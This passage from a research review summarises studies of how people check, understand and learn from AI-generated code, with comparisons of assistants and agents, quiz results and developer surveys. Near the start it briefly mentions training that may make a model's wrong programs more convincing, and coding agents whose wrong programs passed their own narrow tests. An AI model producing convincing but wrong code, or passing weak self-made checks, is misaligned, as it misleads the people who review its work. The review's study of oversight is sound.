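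The dispute over whether ordinary training makes wrong programs more convincing matters less for how well people judge code, because the students were still judging real programs and approved many wrong ones. Even before the disputed training, they approved 29.6% of the wrong programs. The starting model solved about 35% of the problems when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tested it, so someone who rejected every program without looking would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The students were wrong slightly less often than that before the training and clearly more often after it.

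Wrong programs can also pass simple tests even when training has not made the model misleading. Hamdi and colleagues found that coding agents' wrong programs had often passed the agents' own narrow tests. A user who adds two or three simple tests may only repeat the agent's checks and miss the same faults.

### Following the steps or looking at the data

People who analyse data can also judge a program by comparing its output with what they know about the subject. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) asked 22 people at a large software company to check answers from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early tool that wrote and ran code to answer questions about a dataset. The participants' jobs ranged from software engineer to finance manager, and 13 were no more than somewhat comfortable with programming. They could see the tool's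 explanation, its code, and tables of the data at each step.

One task asked for the cheapest time of day to fly to Chennai. The tool found the lowest single fare at each time of day, but the question was about the lowest average fare. The two can give different answers:

| Time of day | Fares | Lowest fare | Average fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | $40, $200, $210 | $40 | $150 |
| Evening | $90, $95, $100 | $90 | $95 |

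In a set of fares invented for illustration, the lowest fare is in the morning, but the average fare is lower in the evening. Code that finds the lowest fare can be free of bugs and still use the wrong method for a question about average fares. One analyst caught the error by working out which steps the task needed and comparing them with the tool's steps.

Other errors were visible without knowledge of the method. An analyst noticed that a list of the most profitable Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*. Another saw that a search for Nivea products had left out the brand Nivea Men. A third planned to check whether a column of percentages added up to 100. People who can't read code can make checks like these, which need only knowledge of the subject or simple arithmetic. But the fares in the Chennai example would all look reasonable, and someone with no steps of their own in mind could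 easily accept them.

In 41 of the 52 checks that Gu and colleagues observed, the analyst began by following what the tool had done. This often worked, but it could also mislead. In one task, the question was how many items bought in November customers had returned. The tool counted units when it should have counted distinct products. An analyst read the tool's explanation and code, formed an expectation from them, and approved the answer because it matched, although both contained the same mistake. An analyst who estimates the answer before reading the explanation is more likely to notice such an error.

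The analysts' backgrounds affected where they looked. A software engineer went straight to the code, while several people with long experience of large datasets went to the tables. One analyst who had never used Python still checked the tool's work by figuring out how to do the task in SQL, a language for querying databases, and comparing those steps with the tool's explanation. Others who couldn't fully follow the code were less confident in their verdicts. Knowing the steps a task required helped more than knowing the language of the code, as in the study by Barke and colleagues.

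These analysts worked under favourable conditions. Gu and colleagues explained the goal of each task, answered questions about the data, and began with a practice example that contained an error, so everyone knew the tool could be wrong. A busy analyst with a new dataset and no such warning would probably catch fewer errors.

### Checking the app instead of the code

Coding agents change what people look at when they check a program. *The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared the Cursor agent with the chat assistant in GitHub Copilot. Eleven students each completed two 20-minute sessions, one with each tool. In one session they worked on their own project, and in the other on a web application they had never seen.

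The researchers counted the checks a student made between one prompt and the next as one cycle. On the unfamiliar project, students read the code in 62% of cycles with the chat assistant and 34% with the agent. On their own projects, the figures were 73% and 29%. Across both projects, they looked at the running application in 47% of cycles with the chat assistant and 83% with the agent. The most common pattern with the agent was to go straight from the prompt to the application without reading the agent's reply or the code.

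Part of this difference comes from the tools. Students had to apply the chat assistant's changes themselves, which gave them a reason to open the code. The tools also differed in their editors and default models, and each student used them on different projects. The study had only 11 students, all from one university, so the exact percentages could easily differ in another group. Still, the drop in code reading was large and fairly consistent (p = 0.006).

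Users can check the results of many requests by looking at the application. A student who asked for a bigger shadow around a button could see at once whether the agent had made one. But a route planner that ignores the length of roads still draws a neat line on the map. To choose between methods, the user has to look at the code, ask about it, or try an input that makes the difference visible. When students used the agent, only 6% of their prompts asked how the code worked or requested a piece of code, compared with 46% when they used the chat assistant.

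The six students who used the agent on the unfamiliar project reported more trust in AI than the five who used it on their own project. The first group's work was not significantly better, so they had no obvious reason for the extra trust. The group is too small to establish a pattern, but overreliance would be a particular concern in unfamiliar code, where people are least able to check a method.

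Schutz and colleagues also recorded brain activity with a headset and concluded that students put in more mental effort with the agent but were less engaged in the outcome. The evidence is weak because the signals were noisy and, for one combination of tool and project, the researchers had usable recordings from only three students.

The study did not compare the students with experienced professionals, but Schutz and colleagues cite research suggesting that the two groups work differently. In one study, people who relied heavily on AI repeated the same request until something worked, while in another, experienced developers kept control of the design. Repeating a request until the application looks right is a poor way to choose an algorithm, because it selects programs by their appearance.

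### What experienced reviewers ask for

On professional software teams, a developer usually submits a code change as a pull request, and a second person approves it, asks for changes or rejects it before it becomes part of the project. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of this process, and asked them the same questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI. Of the respondents, 58% reported more than seven years in software development.

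About 65% said they began with less trust in AI-written changes. They also described different standards for approving them:

| Reviewer's answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through the critical cases is most often enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are most often enough | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
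| Would approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The shift from tests to reasoning is reasonable given the results from Wen and colleagues. Reasoning also suits judging methods, because a reviewer who works through the critical cases can ask what happens when the input is very large or a length is negative. About 20% of reviewers said they would rewrite some of the more complicated logic themselves to check an AI-written change, compared with 11% for a human-written one. A person who could not have chosen the algorithm can neither reason through the critical cases nor rewrite the logic, and so has to rely on tests, which these reviewers consider weaker evidence.

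Whatever their background, reviewers typically rated their trust in AI-written changes one point lower on a five-point scale, and neither years of development nor years of reviewing experience predicted the gap. This result concerns how much reviewers trusted the code, not how accurately they judged it, and the survey included few people with no software background.

People may also behave differently from how they describe themselves. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. Whether the change was labelled as coming from a human or an AI made no clear difference. But in a smaller experiment by Tang and colleagues, with 28 students, those who knew that a language model had written the code checked it more in some ways and performed better on some measures. The evidence on labels is mixed. The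 developers in Singh and colleagues' experiment also accepted more wrong changes when the code was more complex, which fits the study by Wen and colleagues, in which students found tangled programs hard to follow.

Rahman and colleagues also asked what made AI-written changes harder to approve. Of the 158 people who said these changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its business rules, 29.1% code that looked right but was wrong, and 15.8% weak or misleading evidence, such as shallow tests. Reviewers who know the programming language well may still not know the project's business rules.

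## Whether users understand and learn from the code they accept

People who accept a program from an assistant often have to explain, repair or extend it later. This takes comprehension, the ability to say what a given piece of code does, find faults in it and change it. If they later face a different problem, they benefit from skill formation, which means gaining knowledge that carries over to new tasks. The owner of a delivery firm might learn where her route planner stores closed roads and still not know which method to ask for when she wants to pack the vans. Most experiments have measured either comprehension or skill formation, and results for one don't show whether users have gained the other.

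### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks: writing a timer that ticks while other functions run, and writing a routine that fetches records and handles missing ones. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution to both tasks. The other half had only web search and the instructions. The instructions told everyone to work as fast as possible.

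Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on the Trio library without using AI. The quiz covered finding errors, explaining what code did and understanding the library's main ideas. People who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67% (p = 0.010). The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group without the assistant did better at every level of coding experience.

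The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without the assistant making more mistakes and having to fix them. The median participant without the assistant ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with the assistant, and some of these errors arise only when a programmer misunderstands how Trio handles functions that wait. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, and Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type.

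The assistant did not make people significantly faster (p = 0.39), although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts. People with the assistant were faster in a pilot with 20 people, but those without it had lost time on ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main study. An assistant may therefore save more time for people who struggle with the programming language, as many people who cannot evaluate an algorithm do. The gap in quiz scores was even larger in the pilot than in the main study.

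One hour with a library is a small sample of how people learn, and the participants had no reason to expect to need Trio again. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants without technical training who did data science tasks with AI. The consultants' new abilities disappeared when they lost access to the AI.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it.

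| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
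| Kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The correlations in the table don't establish that using the assistant differently would raise a person's score. Shen and Tamkin assigned people to have the assistant or not, but the participants decided how to use it. A programmer who already understood the ideas behind Trio from similar libraries could ask about concepts, while one who was lost would keep asking the assistant to fix the code. Being lost could then explain both the repeated requests and the low score. The groups are also very small, and the 86% comes from two people.

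Most people who asked the assistant for explanations or concepts only matched the 67% average of the group that had no assistant. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores.

### Recognizing and extending one's own program

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with a coding agent, found the largest losses of comprehension. In it, 54 computer science students built a browser game, a version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half used an agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only syntax help and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to assemble the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI.

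After at most 50 minutes, the students answered 12 questions about their own programs. They had not known there would be questions, and they could see only the snippets included in them.

| Question | Agent | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
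| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users barely recognized their own programs, scoring close to the 50% that guessing would give when they chose between two snippets. This result mostly concerns memory. People remember lines they have typed, and a programmer can work well with code that she doesn't remember. The 23-point gap on questions about what a snippet was for is better evidence that agent users understood less.

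The groups did equally well on the last question, which comes closest to testing what someone needs to judge a method. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved without understanding the code. The study is also too small to rule out a true difference of 15 points in either direction.

The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their programs. This time everyone used the restricted chatbot. Former agent users did slightly better, by an amount that could easily be chance. They had started from more complete programs, and they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first program. The researchers estimated that the agent raised the extension score by about 18 percentage points by leaving students with a better program, and lowered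 it by about 20 by leaving them with a poorer understanding of it. Other differences between the groups added about six points, for a total gain of four.

The reversal is less certain than the original result. Agent users did well on the first program regardless of skill, while chatbot users did well mainly if they were skilled. Adjusting for performance on the first program therefore compares ordinary agent users with unusually skilled chatbot users, who would probably have done better on the extension anyway. Balepur and colleagues also adjusted for scores on a web programming quiz that the students took at the start, but with only 12 questions, it can correct for only part of this difference in skill. The two groups' unadjusted results were about equal.

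In both groups, students who did better on that opening quiz understood their programs better. With the agent, though, novices' programs were as good as the experts'. So a teacher or employer who sees only a working website can hardly tell whether the person who submitted it could explain it.

Agent users who approved changes file by file scored 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes by sending another prompt. The file-by-file group had also done better on the opening quiz, and it still scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, no better than students who pasted in the task description. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who asked for explanations were among the best scorers. Both groups that asked for explanations were too small to show much about whether doing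 so works.

The agent users preferred the agent even though they knew that they understood less. They rated their understanding lower than the chatbot users did, and across both groups these ratings matched the test scores fairly well.

### Finding faults in three kinds of code

Few people choose between an agent and a chatbot limited to writing five lines. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) used more ordinary comparisons. Its 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers who knew some Java. Each wrote one short program alone, built another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The programs removed a line break from the end of a text, turned percentages into grades, and calculated invoices. The assistant was Qwen3-32B, an open model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

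After the programs passed a set of tests, the researchers planted faults in them, such as a reversed condition or a number off by one. The participants, who had not known about this task in advance, had to find the faults in their own two programs and in a ready-made version of the third.

| | Self-written | Built with the assistant | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
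| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Share of marked faults that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People understood code they had built with the assistant slightly less well than code they had written themselves, and much better than code they had never seen. The estimated times account for differences in skill and between tasks. The gap between self-written and assistant-built code is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), but the gap between assistant-built and unseen code is beyond reasonable doubt.

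The assistant also cut average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. Searching for faults then took half a minute longer, so people who used the assistant still finished more than nine minutes sooner. However, they missed about one fault in five, compared with one in nine without it. A missed fault in an invoice program could easily waste more than nine minutes, but many programs are less important. Participants did not use the time they saved to do more testing.

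Memory explains part of the difference here too. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in assistant-built code. This makes planted faults an imperfect test. A person who remembers writing "less than" will notice if someone has changed it to "greater than", but if "less than" was wrong from the start, remembering it would only make the line look familiar. The experiment shows that writing code helps people notice when it has changed, but it is weaker evidence that they would find their own original mistakes or the assistant's.

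Oertel and colleagues also measured how much of the final program came from the assistant and how much of each prompt was copied word for word from the task description. People took longer to find faults when either share was high, and when both were high the delay was greater than the two effects added together. People who pasted the task into the assistant and copied its answer understood the result least. Those who rated themselves as more proficient with language models were also slower, taking about 35% more time per fault for each extra point on a five-point scale. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who put little effort into the programming may also have put little effort into finding the faults.

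For someone who could not have written the program, the most relevant column is the one for unseen code, because the realistic alternative to an assistant's program is often one that somebody else wrote, such as a colleague's script or an answer from a website. People seem to understand a program better if they built it with an assistant than if somebody else wrote it. But all of these participants could program, which probably helped them follow the assistant's code, and nine of them still said that generated code usually feels more like unknown code.

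### Cognitive debt

Oertel and colleagues present their experiment as a measurement of cognitive debt, the gap between how well people understand their software and how well they need to understand it to do their work. The phrase builds on "technical debt", a metaphor the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the extra work that releasing immature code early creates later. With cognitive debt, the code may be fine, but somebody will have to learn how it works before they can change it.

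Researchers use the term "cognitive debt" for several things. Kosmyna and colleagues introduced it in a study of essay writing to describe people's declining mental engagement. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies it to teams that lose their shared understanding of a system. Software architects in another study's focus group described it as the risk of accepting responsibility for parts of a system that one does not fully understand. A company could have any of these problems without the others. For example, a team might share little knowledge of its system even though each member understands one part well.

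In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, the debt was about nine extra seconds per fault, plus one extra missed fault in every twelve. That is small, and people cleared it within minutes on such small programs. Most people who use the term worry that the debt will grow if it is left alone, as the metaphor implies. It may well grow, and three participants said they saw little or no difference on programs this short but expected one on larger programs. But the experiment measured the debt only once, on single-function programs, so it provides no evidence about growth.

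Someone who never has to change a program has little cognitive debt by this definition, because they need little understanding of its code. The amount of debt also depends on the task. A baker who uses a scheduling program every day may have no debt until the bakery buys a second oven, but may have a lot once the program has to be changed to handle it.

### Measuring how much people hand over

If handing over more of the work leads to less understanding, it would help to measure how much people hand over. Counting the lines of code that an assistant wrote is a crude measure, because someone who plans every step and has the assistant type it will look the same as someone who pasted in the task. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, count steps of work instead:

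offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

Here *n* is the number of steps a person took with the tool, and *m* is an estimate of how many steps an average person would have taken without it. If a developer took 60 steps and the estimate without the tool is 100, the score is 0.4. Software identifies the person's steps from recordings of the screen, mouse and keyboard, and a language model, GPT-5.2, generates the likely steps without the tool. Human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of the generated steps as plausible.

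Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who built small web applications with AI tools they chose themselves. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, and the average score was higher in the one-hour group (0.45) than in the four-hour group (0.31). Simpler measures, such as the share of code that came from the tool, did not clearly separate the groups.

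The developers then answered ten questions about how their programs worked. Those with higher offloading scores remembered slightly less, but the correlation was only −0.145, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group of 40. About 30% of the developers had relied on the tool fairly heavily and still remembered their programs well. When Padmakumar and colleagues excluded these developers, the correlation among the rest was −0.44. The first figure is more reliable, because excluding people who don't fit a trend makes almost any trend look stronger.

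Five of the 11 people left out said they had used the tool to build features they did not know how to build themselves. One said in an interview that they had planned the work in a long exchange with the model to avoid being limited to one line of thinking. These are only a few experienced developers, but their accounts show that people can rely heavily on an assistant for something beyond their own knowledge and still be able to describe the result.

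The score works less well for people with less knowledge because it compares each person with an average user who could have finished the task alone. If a scientist could not have chosen a solver without months of study, that comparison does not reflect what the scientist would have done without the tool.

### Experiments that found small losses or none

*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, found a smaller loss of understanding than the studies above and a large gain in task completion. In the experiment, 69 students, researchers and professional developers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland did one programming task with AI and one without, in random order, with 75 minutes for each. For the task with AI, everyone had GitHub Copilot and could add any other tool. The median participant completed 84% of the task done with AI and 35% of the one done without it.

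OpenAI's o1 model then wrote questions about each person's program, and the researchers discarded the trivial and meaningless ones. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjusting for the task and the person's background, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the chance of a right answer by about six percentage points, with a plausible range from one to 11. People who used AI could explain a slightly smaller share of their programs, but those programs were much more complete, so they may well have understood more code in total.

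The loss of understanding varied widely and was almost zero among undergraduates. When a dozen master's students wrote a set of software tests, AI raised the median completion from 42.5% to 100%, but their average score on the questions was 55% with AI and 93% without. Martin-Lopez and colleagues suggest that understanding suffers most where AI helps most. This makes sense, because people have less reason to think about a task that the tool finishes for them, but the evidence is tentative because each group had only about six students.

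Two smaller studies found no overall difference in understanding. In one, *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar sports application of about 3,800 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. Copilot helped them work faster and pass more tests, but their scores on questions about the application hardly changed (p = 0.59). The students understood the application about as well with Copilot as without it, but the result is bad news for teachers who use working code as a sign of understanding.

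The order of the sessions makes the result hard to interpret. By the second test, the students had spent half an hour in the same application and knew what sort of questions to expect. Both should have raised their scores, so unchanged scores could hide a loss from using Copilot. Tiredness, however, may have lowered their scores. The students who understood the application best switched from writing code to viewing it 4.7 times as often as the others, but that could be a habit of able programmers rather than the source of their understanding.

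Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension through the AIRELI Persona Taxonomy*, studied 21 people. According to the summary by Oertel and colleagues, overall comprehension was about the same with and without AI, but developers who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to understand the code or apply what they had done to new tasks. As in Shen and Tamkin's study, participants chose how to work, so those who let the AI steer may have had weaker skills to begin with.

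An experiment with 15 or 21 people will usually fail to detect a loss of the size Martin-Lopez and colleagues found. These two studies are good evidence against a large drop in understanding, but they provide no evidence against a modest one.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Assistant | Task | Compared with | Loss with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Chat assistant, GPT-4o | Exercises in a new library | No assistant | 17 points on a quiz about the library |
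| Balepur and colleagues | Agent, GPT-4.1 | A new browser game | Chatbot limited to small snippets | 9 to 37 points on three types of question, about 1 on the fourth |
| Oertel and colleagues | Chat assistant, Qwen3-32B | Programs of one function | No assistant, and unseen code | 8.5 points fewer faults found than in self-written code |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Copilot and any other tool | New programs and changes to existing ones | No assistant | About 6 points on questions about the program |
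| Qiao and colleagues | Copilot | New features in an unfamiliar application | No assistant, always first | None detected |

The losses are measured on different scales, so the table cannot be used to rank the tools. Access to the code may explain some of the differences. Martin-Lopez and colleagues let people look at their code while they answered, as they could at work, and found a small loss. Balepur and colleagues hid the code and found a large loss on questions that relied on memory. Familiarity probably matters as well. The programs in the European experiment included a wish list and a game of Snake, which most programmers can follow even if they didn't write the code. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the ideas were new to the participants, which is closer to the position of someone who accepts an algorithm they have never heard of.

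Unexpected tests may also make the learning losses look larger. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 people in each, in which people who handed part of a task to a tool did better on the task but worse on an unexpected memory test. The harm to memory almost disappeared when people had to use the tool but knew about the test in advance. A user who knows that she will have to maintain a program might therefore learn more from it than the students in these experiments did.

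The studies also used different models, all well behind current ones. Before their experiment, Oertel and colleagues gave their assistant the grade-calculating task ten times, and its first attempt failed every time. Participants who got that task had to work out what had gone wrong, and may have learned something from doing so. A current model would probably get it right on the first attempt. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from coding agents, which require less effort from their users. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model could either improve or reduce understanding, since its code might also be closer to what the user expects.

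### Whether people can say when a method fails

In the experiments with a known schedule, people took the tests in the same session in which they wrote the code. None of these experiments tested people six months later, when even those who had written a program themselves would have forgotten much of it. The advantage of having written the code might shrink by then, because some of it was memory, or people might relearn their own programs faster than others would. The essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues followed people over several sessions. Those who had used ChatGPT remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part in the last session, and findings about essay writing may not apply to programming.

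The researchers also set tasks in which the method was either given or hardly mattered. Writing a program that turns percentages into grades, for example, doesn't require choosing between algorithms. None of these experiments tested whether people who accept an algorithm can later say when it will fail, which the delivery firm would need to know about its route planner.

Some of the questions came close to testing whether users could judge the choice of algorithm. Balepur and colleagues asked what would happen if a snippet changed, and found no loss with AI. Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked open questions, including some about why the person had chosen a particular approach, and found that AI cut the odds of a right answer by about half. But participants could read the code while writing their answers, and someone who never made the choice could still make up a sensible reason for it afterwards.

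A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could have people without training in algorithms build a route planner with an assistant. They could then show the participants maps of a regular street grid, a real town, and a hilly district where an electric van gains charge going downhill, and ask on which maps they would trust the planner's answer. Few of these people could write a planner alone, so a comparison group could answer the same questions about one that someone else had built.

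## How developers and scientists check code in everyday work

In experiments, researchers know which programs are wrong, so they can measure how often people misjudge code. Nobody keeps a record of which programs are wrong in everyday work. The evidence there comes from what people say about their own checks and from the logs of companies that make coding assistants.

### How scientists checked one piece of code

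In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty analysed 527 written accounts from a survey in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided the result was acceptable. Nearly all worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and 62% mainly used ChatGPT. O'Brien and colleagues could classify 506 of the accounts, some of which mentioned several checks.

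| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used knowledge of the subject, or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Asked a second AI tool | 0.4% |

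A program that runs without crashing can still fail silently. O'Brien and colleagues counted phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent mentioned a set of automated tests. Some respondents probably did more than they wrote down, so the figures for stricter checks are minimums.

The low figure for automated tests is also partly due to the question, which asked about a single task. When asked about their general habits, 28.7% of the same people said they regularly used unit tests, small automated tests of individual parts of a program. That is ten times the share who mentioned automated tests for the task they described. Many of those tasks were small, such as changing the colours in a chart, and few people would write a test for that.

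The choice of method matters most in mathematical or scientific computing and in statistical analysis, two of the survey's 13 types of task. People reported more varied checks for these two than for debugging, where the aim is often just to get rid of an error message.

| Task | Accounts | Ran the code | Only ran the code | Used more than one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 88 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
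| Mathematical or scientific computing | 59 | 53% | 12% | 58% |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 44% | 13% | 51% |

Many of the people doing mathematical work had already chosen a method and asked the assistant to turn equations from an article or textbook into code. Some then compared the output with published results or worked out a few values by hand. These checks can expose a wrong method as well as a coding mistake, because the expected answer doesn't come from the assistant.

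One respondent needed a function "with heavy math that I didn't fully understand", which is much the same position as that of a user who cannot evaluate an algorithm. The respondent tested the function by checking that it returned the expected results. This is sensible, but easy inputs can hide a bad method, as with the normal equations.

In the statistical accounts, some people asked the assistant to recommend a method. One described the patterns in a dataset and asked how to find them by clustering, which means sorting similar items into groups. The assistant suggested k-means, a standard clustering method, and a plot to help choose the number of groups. K-means divides the data into as many groups as the user requests, so the code will produce a tidy picture even if the data contain no real groups. A user could learn more by running the same program on random data and seeing whether the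 groups look just as convincing.

Other respondents used stronger checks. One tried the generated code on a small dataset whose regression result they already knew. Another reran one of their models without the assistant's function and compared the two answers.

How carefully people checked code varied over time. One admitted to reading less of the code and relying more on running it as a project grew longer and more complicated. An assistant can also help check code when a person already suspects what is wrong. A respondent who was reviewing a scientific paper described an apparent error to ChatGPT and gave it the paper's 2,000 lines of code, and ChatGPT found the mistake at once.

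### Confidence did not track the checks

The respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task alone, in the tool, and in their own evaluation of its output. Confidence in doing the task alone rose with programming experience, while confidence in the tool stayed flat. Respondents with less than about four years of experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more.

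O'Brien and colleagues suggest that beginners may use these tools for work they couldn't do alone, while experienced programmers use them to save time. If so, the people who most need to check the code are the least able to. The flat line for confidence in the tool may partly result from the survey's design, because people described tasks for which they had chosen to use AI, and they would seldom have chosen a tool they distrusted.

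Experienced programmers were more confident in their evaluations, but they did not report more checks or clearly different ones. Across all respondents, confidence in the evaluation was not reliably related to the type or number of checks. It was more closely related to respondents' confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (0.30), though each accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

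Some people may trust the tool instead of checking its code. Short written accounts may also be too crude to show a link between checking and confidence. In either case, when a scientist is sure about generated code, a colleague should still ask how the scientist checked it.

### Why surveys of professionals seem to disagree

Professional developers usually have more formal ways of checking code than scientists, but surveys give conflicting impressions of how much developers use them. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) surveyed 1,149 developers worldwide in October 2025. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. TestMu AI's *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) is a press release that does not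 state how many teams answered. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) describes a New Relic study of US technology companies.

| Survey | What it asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Always checking AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project's history) | 48% completely agreed, 27% somewhat agreed |
| De Souza Santos and colleagues | Being comfortable using generated code in production without human review | Most said no |
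| Help Net Security, on New Relic | Often releasing generated code without checking it line by line | Most said yes |
| TestMu AI | Having merged generated code or tests (added them to the main project) without fully understanding them | 81% had |

One developer could truthfully give all four majority answers. She might run tests before every commit and refuse to release unreviewed code, but her reviews might often be quick, and she might once have merged a file she only half understood.

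Small changes in the wording of a survey result can greatly change its meaning. In Sonar's survey, 48% of developers completely agreed that they "always check" generated code, another 27% somewhat agreed, and only 14% disagreed. ITPro left out "always" and reported that fewer than half of developers said they review generated code before committing it. Similarly, Sonar's widely quoted finding that 96% of developers do not fully trust generated code to work correctly counts everyone who did not completely agree that they trust it.

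In the TestMu AI survey, 81% of teams had at least once merged something they didn't fully understand. Far fewer did so regularly. The share was 29% among teams that use one language model to score another's output and 15% among other teams.

The survey doesn't show that using a second model causes the problem. A second model's approval could make people less careful, but teams with more generated code than they can read may also be the most likely to adopt one.

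Commercial interests may have influenced which figures the companies emphasized. Sonar sells software that checks code, TestMu AI sells testing tools, and New Relic sells software that monitors running programs. All three benefit if companies worry about unchecked code. Sonar also says its customers are 44% less likely to have outages caused by generated code, but companies that buy such tools may already be more careful than others.

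De Souza Santos and colleagues had no product to sell, but their sample was small and came mainly from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. More than a quarter of the participants were data scientists. The researchers aimed to describe a range of experiences and caution against treating the results as estimates for the whole profession.

In their survey, most participants would not release generated code without review, but about half said they often or very often turned to a language model for advice before other resources, such as documentation or colleagues. Senior developers did this less often. Some participants said they would consult colleagues or documentation only when the language model was unavailable. In Sonar's survey, 74% of respondents said their team or company used AI to research technical solutions or explore libraries.

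A developer might ask an assistant which library to use, let it write the code and then review every line. She could catch many coding mistakes this way, but she might not learn that another method would have been better. A colleague might have told her that before she started.

*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* may give a more direct account of these decisions. Its researchers have surveyed 163 professionals in Finland and plan to interview 20 to 50 people about why they prefer some checks to others.

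### Students who lost track of their own code

Multiple-choice questions can miss a loss of control that people describe readily in conversation. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada. Teams of four or five spent a term designing and building a web application. The teaching staff encouraged them to use AI, especially for writing code, hoping this would leave more time for design. The researchers gave the students three surveys and held four group discussions with eight of the teams.

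Students repeatedly said that they, not the AI, had decided the architecture, meaning how the software is divided into parts and how those parts connect, but their examples suggested otherwise. One had asked AI which files were needed for a working back end, the part of a web application that users don't see, and what to put in them. Cassee and colleagues point out that these choices determine much of the architecture. A student who thinks of them as routine setup will not realize that the AI has made a design decision, and will answer incorrectly when surveyed about who made the decisions.

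In one discussion, the moderator asked students what they did when AI gave them information they couldn't check. One said, "I would try to keep going." Another said, "Cross your fingers", and four more nodded. Problems often appeared later, in code that the students had produced but could not understand. One described fixing an error, getting a new one, and not knowing whether the project was any closer to working. Students who got stuck often asked AI for more help instead of working out what the code did, which left them more dependent on AI.

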